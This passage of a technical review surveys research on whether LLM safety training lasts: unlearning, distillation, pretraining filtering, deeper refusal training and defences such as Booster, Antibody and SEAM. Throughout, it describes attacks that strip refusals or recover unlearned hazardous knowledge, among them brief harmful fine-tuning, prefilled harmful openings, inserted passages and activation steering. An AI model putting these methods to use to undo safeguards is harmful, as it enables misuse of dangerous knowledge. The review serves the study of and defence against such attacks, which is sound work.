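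Harmful fine-tuning may work similarly, since compliant answers also tend to start alike. If similar wording brings answers back, varying the wording during unlearning should make recovery harder. Yoon and colleagues paraphrased the questions in many ways before unlearning them and found that recovery was harder.

Other researchers have restored unlearned answers without retraining, so they can't have retaught the answers through the weights. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, translated TOFU into four more languages. In Qwen2.5-7B, unlearning two authors in English lowered the model's score on English questions about them from 93 to about 3. The researchers compared the model's activations before and after unlearning and used the difference to find a single direction that would counteract the change. Steering along this direction recovered about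 50 percent of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and 90 percent in Google's Gemma-2-9B.

Their main unlearning method resembles refusal training more than most unlearning methods do. They used DPO to make the model prefer "I don't know" to the true answer, much as a developer might use it to make a model prefer a refusal to a harmful answer. Unlearning mostly changed the later layers, which turn the model's internal representations into words. It left largely intact the representations that different languages share in earlier layers. One would expect this pattern if the model still retrieved the answer but then failed to output it.

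The single steering direction seems unlikely to have carried the answers to 40 different questions, though it could have carried some information about the two authors because it came from a comparison with the model that still knew the answers. The model had also learned about these authors only recently, through fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger couldn't recover most fine-tuned birthdays after two of their three unlearning methods, so whether unlearning hides or removes such facts seems to depend on the method.

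Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, recovered answers from unlearned models by changing only the question. The models had stopped responding to the keywords that used to lead them to the right answer. Emphasising those keywords recovered an average of 51.2 percent of the answers about news articles and 30.7 percent of those about the Harry Potter books across six unlearning methods, compared with 33.8 and 15.3 percent for a simpler way of eliciting the answers. The researchers tried many combinations of keywords for each question, so a few of the recovered answers may have been correct by chance. They also found that unlearning could damage general ability by penalising every word in the unwanted text, including common words that the model needs for other text too.

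### Copying the behaviour into a new network

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether these methods fail only because they are imperfect. If so, a model that answered exactly like one without the knowledge would have lost it. They trained a language model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and an otherwise identical model, which they call the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle's predictions on both languages until the KL divergence between them was close to zero.

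The bilingual model's outputs now showed no more knowledge of Korean than the oracle's, but when the researchers trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned much faster. The same happened with models that had learned to add, subtract, multiply and divide and then imitated an oracle that could only add and subtract. Most relearning studies lack a control like the oracle. Comparing the models with it shows that two models can give nearly identical answers even when only one of them retains a hidden skill.

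This seriously undermines any attempt to infer what a model knows from how it behaves. Refusal tests and KL divergence on harmful text both measure only outputs, so neither a perfect refusal score nor a low KL divergence can show that safety training removed anything.

Lee, Foote and colleagues also trained a new, randomly initialised network to imitate the oracle's outputs, which is called distillation. It behaved like the bilingual model trained to imitate the oracle, but learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle itself. The new network is trained only on the outputs, so it can't learn a skill that never shows in them.

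In practice a developer won't have an oracle to copy, so Lee, Foote and colleagues unlearned Korean, or multiplication and division, with three ordinary methods and distilled the unlearned models into new networks. The new networks relearned the material much more slowly than the unlearned models did, and in some cases about as slowly as a model that had never seen it. The benefit depended on how well the original unlearning had worked. Distillation helped less after a method that left 6.8 percent accuracy on multiplication and division and only 62 percent on addition and subtraction than after one that left 1.3 and 80 percent.

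Distilling a large model from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it. If θ is one of its weights and N is random noise, the damaged weight is

(1 − α)θ + αβN

where α sets how much of the original weight to replace and β sets the size of the noise. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, a weight of 2 and a noise value of 0.5 would give 0.8 + 0.03, or 0.83. The damaged model then learns to imitate the undamaged one. More damage made relearning slower but took longer to repair. At the strongest settings, this matched the resistance of a model retrained without the unwanted data, at 60 to 80 percent of the computing cost. It also required labels for only about 0.01 percent of the pretraining data, whereas perfect filtering would require someone to check all of it.

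The method worked less well on Gemma-2-2B, a model that someone might use in practice. It slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge but lowered scores on a broad knowledge test by 4.88 percent on average. Other methods achieved a similar balance between safety and general ability. The researchers think they trained too little, since they distilled the model on text amounting to only 0.015 percent of its pretraining data. Their relearning tests on the small models also stopped after 500 steps, so they would have missed any difference that appears only with longer training.

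### Leaving the knowledge out from the start

The most direct way to keep a model from learning something is to leave it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had removed documents that seemed related to biological weapons.

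Their strictest filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a long list, about 8 percent of the pretraining text. A milder version passed some of the flagged documents to a classifier, which put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

On the original multiple-choice test, always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent. To measure knowledge rather than test-taking skill, the researchers removed questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options together. On that version, the filtered models performed no better than chance.

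The researchers then trained the models on text about the missing subject. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training. Earlier safeguards added after pretraining had consistently failed within several hundred steps, and often much sooner. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text restored none of the missing knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful subjects.

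O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't many in absolute terms, because anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain than the compute. Their models were also fairly weak, and a stronger model might learn the missing subject faster from the same text.

These results put the different safeguards in a rough order:

| Safeguard | Training applied afterwards | What happened |
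|---|---|---|
| Refusal training (Llama-2-7B-Chat) | 6 steps on harmful answers | Harmful answers rose from 1.5 to 87.9 percent |
| Unlearning and similar methods | Several hundred steps or fewer | Unwanted knowledge or behaviour consistently returned |
| Unlearning, then distillation into a new network | 500 steps on the unlearned material | In the best cases, relearning was about as slow as in a model that never had the skill |
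| Filtering before pretraining | Up to 10,000 steps on the missing subject | The models continued to resist |

The gap between the first two safeguards and the last two is large, but the exact numbers are hard to compare because the models, batches and tests all differed. The table doesn't show that filtering works better than distillation, since the distilled networks learned at about the same rate as a never-exposed model throughout testing. Six steps of harmful fine-tuning changed whether a model answered, while the later tests measured whether it knew the answer.

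Still, the filtered models show roughly how long it takes to teach a model dangerous knowledge it never had, which the refusal studies did not. If thousands of steps on relevant text aren't enough, six steps on 100 examples can't have taught Llama-2-7B-Chat the content of its harmful answers. This supports the gate account's claim that the model had the knowledge before fine-tuning.

A filtered model can also still use information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology with the help of another model and supplied a passage containing each answer. The filtered and unfiltered models all did well on these questions. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore pass on harmful information that it never learned. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the passages, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied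 passage.

### When general skill fills the gap

Hazardous biology depends on many precise facts that a model is unlikely to work out for itself, but a model that understands software well already has much of what it needs for hacking. In an October 2026 case described in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the Chinese AI company Moonshot left material about cyberattacks out of the model's training because it planned to let anyone download the weights.

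On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without these cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks. The released model solved 81 percent, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3 percent. The cuts doubled the failure rate from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the released model still achieved about 83 percent of the uncut version's improvement over K3.

General programming skill can probably make up for much of the material Moonshot left out. But K3.1 Pro's training data wasn't filtered from the start. Moonshot built the model by training K3 further, and K3 could already solve a third of the tasks. Some of the hacking knowledge may have come from K3's training, and better programming skill may have helped K3.1 Pro use it. The filter may also have missed relevant documents. Separating these explanations would require pretraining a model of similar ability without the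 material from the beginning.

For a skill like this, the never-trained control is less useful. A model that programs well but was never trained in hacking might learn it in very few steps. If an unlearned model relearned hacking just as quickly, we couldn't tell from the comparison whether unlearning had removed the skill, and the model could be as dangerous as before.

### Knowledge and the decision to refuse

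Results about knowledge may not apply to refusal, which is a decision about how to respond. A model can try to help with a harmful request without knowing anything useful about it. O'Brien and colleagues compared their results with earlier attempts to filter toxic and otherwise harmful text. Models trained on that filtered text didn't consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered text, and some were easier to jailbreak. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as being toxic or trying to comply with harmful requests.

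Harmful fine-tuning could therefore restore willingness, knowledge or both. The models that O'Brien and colleagues released could help separate the two. Researchers could give the filtered and unfiltered models the same refusal training, undo it with examples from unrelated subjects, and record how soon each model complied and how accurate its answers were. If both models started complying equally fast but only the unfiltered one answered correctly, the fine-tuning would have restored willingness without adding knowledge. If refusal training had destroyed some of the unfiltered model's knowledge, that model would also answer less accurately than an unfiltered model that had never learned to refuse. The released models haven't had instruction training, so researchers would first have to train them to respond to requests, using data that also excludes the biology that was filtered out.

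## Training methods meant to make refusal last

Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining only helps developers who are starting a new model. Most safety training begins with a model that already has dangerous knowledge, so the model has to keep refusing despite unusual prompts and later changes to its weights. How hard this is depends on who controls the model. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can choose the training method and monitor the responses, but once a company releases the weights, anyone can train them however they like.

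If refusal depends on a switch near the start of the response, as in the gate account, then teaching the model to refuse later in the response should protect it when the response opens with harmful text. Guarding the first few tokens during fine-tuning should also preserve refusal. Neither method would remove the model's ability to produce harmful content, so someone with the weights could still access it.

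### Refusals that start late

Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on responses that start harmfully and then turn into a refusal. They used 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and minimised

0.2 × (loss on the refusal, given the first k tokens of the harmful answer) + 0.8 × (loss on ordinary responses)

For half of the training examples k was zero, and for the rest it was a random number from 1 up to a limit. The ordinary responses came from the original model, so the second term preserved that model's other behaviour. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers from models trained with three different limits, when they were given part of a harmful answer to continue.

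| Harmful tokens in place | Original model | Limit of 5 | Limit of 25 | Limit of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 56.1 | 30.6 | 6.4 | 3.4 |
| 40 | 57.0 | 41.8 | 15.2 | 4.5 |
| 160 | 47.9 | 40.0 | 22.7 | 6.7 |

The protection was strongest at the depths that training covered and weaker beyond them. But training on openings of at most 25 tokens still halved the rate at 160 tokens, so some of what the model learned at shallow depths evidently carried over to greater ones.

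The model with a limit of 100 also resisted other attacks better than the original model. A suffix attack, which adds an optimised string of text to the request, succeeded 18.4 percent of the time, compared with 36.5 percent for the original. Requests disguised as code still succeeded 53.5 percent of the time, down from 82.5 percent. Perhaps the model did not detect the harm in the disguised requests, and so did not switch back to refusing. The training lowered a general helpfulness score only slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5.

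Extra safety training alone doesn't explain the improvement. Lyu and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary refusals and another on refusals that followed 50 tokens of a harmful answer. When supplied with the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer, the first copy gave harmful answers 80.4 percent of the time and the second 9.0 percent. This experiment resembles the test of missing openings proposed earlier, since only the second copy trained on harmful openings. The result suggests that a fading training signal isn't the main obstacle to deeper refusal, at least in supervised fine-tuning. It fits equally well with the view that models learn little from predictable text, because a refusal in the middle of a harmful answer is hard to predict.

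### How far the protection reaches

In the same experiment, the second copy's rate of harmful answers rose from 9.0 to 20.9 percent when the opening was 100 tokens long, twice the length used in training. Zhang and colleagues gave 500-token openings to a version of Gemma-2-9B-IT trained with the method Qi and colleagues proposed. It refused between 47 and 61 percent of requests, depending on the test set, while the original model refused almost none. Zhang and colleagues conclude that deeper training only moves the point of failure further into the response.

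The harmful text can also come after a refusal has begun. Lyu and colleagues had shown that a short harmful passage inserted into a refusal often makes a model comply, and they built a training method around this weakness. For each refusal, they tried the passage at 32 random positions and gave each position a score:

score = (average log-probability of the harmful continuation) − (average log-probability of the likeliest new refusal)

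If the two averages were −0.5 and −2.0 at one position and −1.2 and −0.9 at another, the scores would be 1.5 and −0.3. The model would then be trained to refuse at the first position, where it most strongly favours the harmful continuation.

| Training | 100-token passage inserted into a refusal | 100-token harmful opening |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 85.8 | 84.3 |
| Refusals after harmful openings | 34.3 | 20.9 |
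| Refusals at the worst position | 5.9 | 21.2 |

The figures are percentages of harmful answers. Training at the worst position greatly improved resistance to inserted passages but did no better against harmful openings. Inserted passages may be easier to resist because the model can return to the earlier part of the refusal, which is still in the context. If so, the model learned to resume a refusal more than it learned to stop harmful text wherever it appears.

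Bach and colleagues tried to finish what they regard as incomplete safety training. They trained each model to imitate a "teacher" whose logits were 1.2 times those of the aligned model minus 0.2 times those of the base model. The teacher therefore exaggerates the changes that alignment made. If alignment had lowered a token's logit from 5 to 3, for example, the teacher would lower it further, to 2.6. A second term penalised the squared logits of the 100 tokens that the base model favoured most strongly relative to the aligned one. This penalty pulls logits towards zero, so it lowers positive ones but raises negative ones.

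In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the penalty reduced the success rate of harmful openings from 23.0 to 0.5 percent. The rate was 0.8 percent with the simpler method of Qi and colleagues, which adds harmful openings to the training data. After fine-tuning on harmless instructions, a harm measure was 4.4 with either method, compared with 21.4 with neither. The penalty therefore has no clear advantage over the simpler method. Harmful openings still worked more often on newer models, where the penalty reduced their success rate from above 85 percent to 14.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 44.3 percent for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct.

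Zhang and colleagues' method, Any-Depth Alignment, does not train the model. It relies on the finding that inserting an assistant header often brings refusal back. At regular intervals, the system makes a temporary copy of the response, inserts the header and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the system stops the response. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues the original response. A second version generates no extra text and instead applies a simple classifier to the model's activations at the header. It caught nearly all harmful responses at depths of up to 2,500 tokens.

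In effect, this adds a new gate at many points in the response and uses the model's own recognition of harm to operate it. That recognition largely survived harmful fine-tuning, after which the classifier still caught about 90 percent of harmful responses in Gemma-2 and nearly all of them in Llama-2. But the gate is part of the system that runs the model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who runs the weights on their own computer can leave it out.

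### Stronger suppression and safer reasoning

Two methods from 2026 are meant to make safety training more thorough. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* orders DPO examples by difficulty. It measures how similar the untrained model's response is to the safe and unsafe responses in each pair, and treats the pair as easy if the model's response is already closer to the safe one. Training has three stages of increasing difficulty, and after each stage the current model becomes the new reference copy.

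In models that started without refusals, harmful openings succeeded less often than after standard DPO. The success rate fell from 41.6 to 29.1 percent in a Llama model, from 60.0 to 23.5 percent in a Qwen model and from 34.2 to 15.3 percent in a Yi model.

The method's stronger suppression of late unsafe tokens seems to reflect stronger suppression overall more than greater depth. Suppression grew about threefold over the whole response, so late tokens gained no more than early ones. Replacing the reference copy could explain much of the increase. In the ideal solution for DPO, each stage multiplies a response's probability by exp(reward/β), so three stages that learned the same reward would triple the logarithm of the suppression. A new reference copy also resets the weight of each training pair to 0.5, which keeps the gradient from fading. However, an older method with the same three stages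 but random order within each one protected less well, so the order of examples within a stage also matters.

Reasoning models need protection over a much longer text, because their thinking can contain harmful details even if the final answer is a refusal. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning with four rewards on harmful requests. The model was rewarded if its thinking assessed the request's safety, if neither the thinking nor the answer contained harmful material, if the two agreed, and if the refusal offered useful advice. This makes the harm score depend on details far into the response, which should move the harm horizon later.

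In the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, the share of responses with safe answers rose from 94.6 to 98.8 percent, and the share whose thinking passed a safety test rose from 38.0 to 73.0 percent. A model can evidently refuse reliably without reasoning well about the danger. These scores cover whole passages of reasoning, so they don't show how strongly the model suppresses harmful tokens at a given depth.

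Sun and colleagues also tried to keep safety training from damaging the model's reasoning. When the safety gradient conflicts with the gradient for ordinary reasoning tasks, they remove the conflicting part of the safety gradient. For example, if the safety gradient were (3, −2) and the reasoning gradient (0, 1), they would change the safety gradient to (3, 0). Accuracy on maths, coding and knowledge tests stayed about the same, but the share of harmless requests that a smaller model refused rose from 4.7 to 47.7 percent. Adding harmless requests to the training data reduced it only to 22.3 percent.

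### Deeper refusal under fine-tuning

The methods so far change how a model responds, but if the gate account is right, they should protect less against changes to the weights. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned their deeper model on the same 100 harmful examples they had used on the original. The deeper model gave harmful answers to 55.2 percent of requests, compared with 88.9 percent for the original. It did much better after fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, giving harmful answers to 2.1 percent of requests, compared with 23.4 percent for the original.

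Zhang and colleagues were more pessimistic about harmless training. After only 50 steps on ordinary instructions, their deeply aligned Gemma model's refusal rate fell from 90 to 10 percent when its response already contained 100 harmful tokens. Both results can be right, because Qi and colleagues tested direct requests, while Zhang and colleagues tested responses that were already harmful. Fine-tuning may first remove the newly learned refusals partway through a response and leave the usual refusal at the start intact. The models and training data also differed, so this explanation needs a test on a single model.

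### Guarding the first five tokens

A company that runs the fine-tuning can also change the loss. Qi and colleagues designed one that lets a token's probability rise only so far above its value in the aligned model. It multiplies the usual gradient for each token by

weight = 2 / (1 + rᵝ)

where r is the token's current probability divided by its probability in the aligned model, and β sets the strength of the restraint. At the start r is 1, so the weight is 1 and training proceeds as usual. Suppose a compliant opening token has become ten times as likely. With β at 2, its weight falls to 0.02 and it has almost no further effect. With β at 0.1, the weight is still 0.89.

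They applied a strong restraint to the first five tokens and a weak one to the rest, and compared this with applying the same restraint to every token. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each column comes from a separate fine-tuning run.

| Restraint | Harmful answers after harmful fine-tuning (%) | Maths accuracy after maths fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 41.7 |
| Weak on all tokens | 86.2 | 39.4 |
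| Strong on the first five tokens only | 4.6 | 37.4 |
| Strong on all tokens | 0.5 | 2.1 |

Changing how training treats the five opening tokens made the difference between 86.2 and 4.6 percent, even though the model could still learn the rest of each harmful answer. This is some of the best evidence that refusal of direct requests depends on the opening. For the same reason, the model might readily continue a harmful opening, which a test with direct requests wouldn't reveal.

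The protection also depends on starting with smaller training steps. The restraint has no effect until the probabilities have moved, so the first few steps can do damage before then. When Qi and colleagues used full-sized steps from the start, the share of harmful answers rose from 4.6 to 29.1 percent.

With harmless data, smaller initial steps were nearly enough without any constraint on particular tokens. They reduced harmful answers after training on dialogue summaries from 23.4 to 3.8 percent. Qi and colleagues suggest that an aligned model assigns high probability to openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help", which most task data lack. This mismatch produces large early gradients on the first tokens, and the resulting changes also weaken refusal. With harmful data, smaller initial steps alone made no difference, presumably because those examples keep training the model against refusal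 until it complies.

### Making harmful data less effective

Other defences prepare the model before anyone fine-tunes it. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Booster*, start from the idea that harmful training works by lowering the loss on harmful answers, so they train the model to make that loss fall more slowly. With f as the loss on refusals and h as the loss on harmful answers, they minimise

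f(w) + λ × [h(w) − h(w − αg/‖g‖)]

Here w is the weights, g is the gradient of h, and α is the length of a simulated step of harmful training. The bracket measures how much that step would lower the harmful loss. If the loss would fall from 2.0 to 1.5 and λ is 5, the penalty is 2.5. For a small step, the bracket is about α‖g‖, so Booster in effect penalises the length of the harmful gradient.

Huang and colleagues aligned several base models in this way and then fine-tuned them on 1,000 examples, of which 90 percent were film reviews to label and 10 percent were harmful. Llama-2-7B then gave harmful answers 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 33.7 percent after ordinary alignment. The share was 11.2 percent compared with 64.3 for Gemma-2-9B, and 1.6 percent compared with 25.5 for Qwen2-7B. The models learned the film-review task as well as before.

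More harmful data weakened the protection. With 2,500 harmful examples instead of 1,000, the Llama model gave harmful answers 50.9 percent of the time. This rose to 71.8 percent when Huang and colleagues had also used only 500 refusals for alignment. The defence is also sensitive to its settings. Raising λ from 5 to 20 improved the result slightly, but at 100 the share of harmful answers reached 77.2 percent, perhaps because the penalty overwhelmed the training on refusals.

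*Antibody* has a similar first stage but describes the goal as a flat region of the harmful loss. It defines sharpness as

L_sharp(θ) = L_harm(θ) − (the lowest L_harm within a distance ρ of θ)

where θ stands for the weights. Among the models with the least sharpness, it looks for the one with the lowest loss on refusals. Each training step follows the refusal gradient and adds only as much of the sharpness gradient as it needs for sharpness to fall by a set amount. Suppose the refusal gradient is (−0.5, 2), the sharpness gradient is (1, 0), and the step requires a product of at least 0.1 with the sharpness gradient. The refusal gradient alone gives −0.5, so the method adds 0.6 times the sharpness gradient and steps along (0.1, 2). With a constant multiplier, this would be the same as Booster.

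In the second stage, while the provider fine-tunes the model on a customer's data, Antibody weights each example in a batch, using what the model learned in alignment to reduce the influence of harmful ones. The two stages should support each other, since a model that still refuses is better at separating harmful examples from harmless ones. But the second stage only works if whoever runs the fine-tuning chooses to use it.

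### A plateau and a floor

Both defences aim for small gradients on harmful data while the model still refuses. Temporary jailbreaking relies instead on saturation, which makes the gradients small once the model complies. This difference affects how long the gradients stay small.

A flattened model that refuses is on a plateau of the harmful loss, while a model that complies is near the minimum. If the refusing model gives a harmful opening token a probability of 0.01, the loss on that token is 4.6, and that loss would have to fall to about 0.1 before the model complied reliably. The loss must therefore slope downward somewhere between the two models.

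Suppose the weights have to move a distance of 10 before the model complies, and the loss falls by 4.5 on the way, for an average slope of 0.45. If flattening reduces the slope to 0.05 over the first unit, the remaining nine must average about 0.49. Booster and Antibody flatten the loss only around the starting weights, so enough training can move the model out of the flat region. This would explain why Booster worked well with 1,000 examples and much less well with 2,500.

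A small gradient also doesn't always produce a small step, because common training algorithms rescale gradients by their recent size. When most of the data are harmless, those examples set the scale and weak harmful gradients have little effect. In a purely harmful dataset, there would be no larger gradients to set the scale, so the weak ones could still produce large steps. Flattening may therefore suit a provider with mixed customer data better than a developer who releases the weights.

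Booster may not rely entirely on a plateau. *Antibody* argues that training on refusals forces the harmful loss to stay high. Yet Huang and colleagues found that the Booster model's harmful loss started relatively low and fell slowly, while the ordinarily aligned model's started high and fell quickly to a lower level. The average loss can be low even when the loss on the first token is high, so a model can refuse and still predict the rest of the harmful answer well. If Booster has this effect, its gradients are small partly because of saturation, and the model might readily continue a harmful opening. Testing the model with prefills would show whether it does.

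SEAM, a defence from 2025, trains the model so that the gradient on harmful data points away from the gradient on ordinary data, instead of shrinking the harmful gradient. Anyone who then lowers the harmful loss also raises the ordinary loss, so the model loses general ability as it learns to comply. For example, if the harmful gradient were (2, 0) and the ordinary gradient (−3, 1), their dot product would be −6, and a harmful training step of size 0.01 would raise the ordinary loss by about 0.06.

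SEAM needs a substantial harmful gradient, because a step of nearly zero length would do no damage, whereas Booster aims to make that gradient small. It is also unclear whether harmful fine-tuning under SEAM removes the lost ability or only hides it, much as unlearning often hides facts. Recovery after a short course of ordinary training would show that the ability had only been hidden.

### Resistance under changed conditions

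A defence can look durable because its designers tested it against only one kind of training. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, also led by Qi, examined this problem using two earlier defences. RepNoise is designed to turn a model's activations on harmful text into random noise, and TAR simulates attacks during training to keep the loss on harmful data high afterwards. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that both defences failed in some of the later tests and describe these failures as corner cases. But one successful attack is enough to defeat a defence on released weights, since anyone can repeat the attack and share the result.

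Comparisons in later papers also suggest that these defences are weak, even without a determined attacker. In tests by Huang and colleagues, a Llama-2-7B model protected by RepNoise gave harmful answers 32.1 percent of the time after the film-review training, hardly better than the 33.7 percent for ordinary alignment. On Qwen2-7B, RepNoise did worse than ordinary alignment, at 33.9 percent compared with 25.5. Vaccine, an earlier defence from the same group, helped a lot when the data contained few harmful examples but made almost no difference with 2,500 training examples, 10 percent of them harmful. Bach and colleagues found that Vaccine lowered their harm measure by only about five points after harmless fine-tuning of three models. Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with, so these comparisons may be somewhat unfair to the older defences.

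Booster's own results vary just as much. When the main task was following general instructions instead of labelling reviews, it reduced harmful answers only from 40.7 to 36.7 percent. The longer training may have been the cause, since that experiment made five times as many passes through the data. *Antibody* argues more generally that defences that act only before fine-tuning can't adapt if the fine-tuning is longer or more aggressive than expected.

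A provider can repair a model after such failures. Bach and colleagues applied their training to three models that harmless fine-tuning had made less safe, and reduced the harm measure from between 21 and 26 to 1.0 or less. But in one test, harmful openings still succeeded 44.5 percent of the time, close to the 47.4 percent for the model before fine-tuning. The repair restored refusal of direct requests but left it about as shallow as it was before fine-tuning.

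Once the weights are released, the developer can no longer step in. The table shows what each method depends on after release and what it probably leaves in the weights.

| Method | Control needed after release | What remains in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training on late refusals | None | The same knowledge behind a deeper refusal |
| Checks at inserted headers | How the model generates text | The original model, with its shallow refusal |
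| Restraint on the first tokens | The loss used in fine-tuning | The original model, with its shallow refusal |
| Flattening the harmful loss | None | Refusal and knowledge, with small harmful gradients nearby |
| Discounting harmful examples | The weight of each training example | Whatever the earlier alignment left |
| SEAM | None | Knowledge that is costly to unlock without losing general ability |

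Unlike filtering and distillation, the methods in the table are not designed to erase dangerous knowledge. Those that need no control over the model after release can still make misuse slower or more expensive. To measure by how much, testers would have to find how much training it takes to break each defence, across many kinds of training, instead of reporting a single score after one fixed run.
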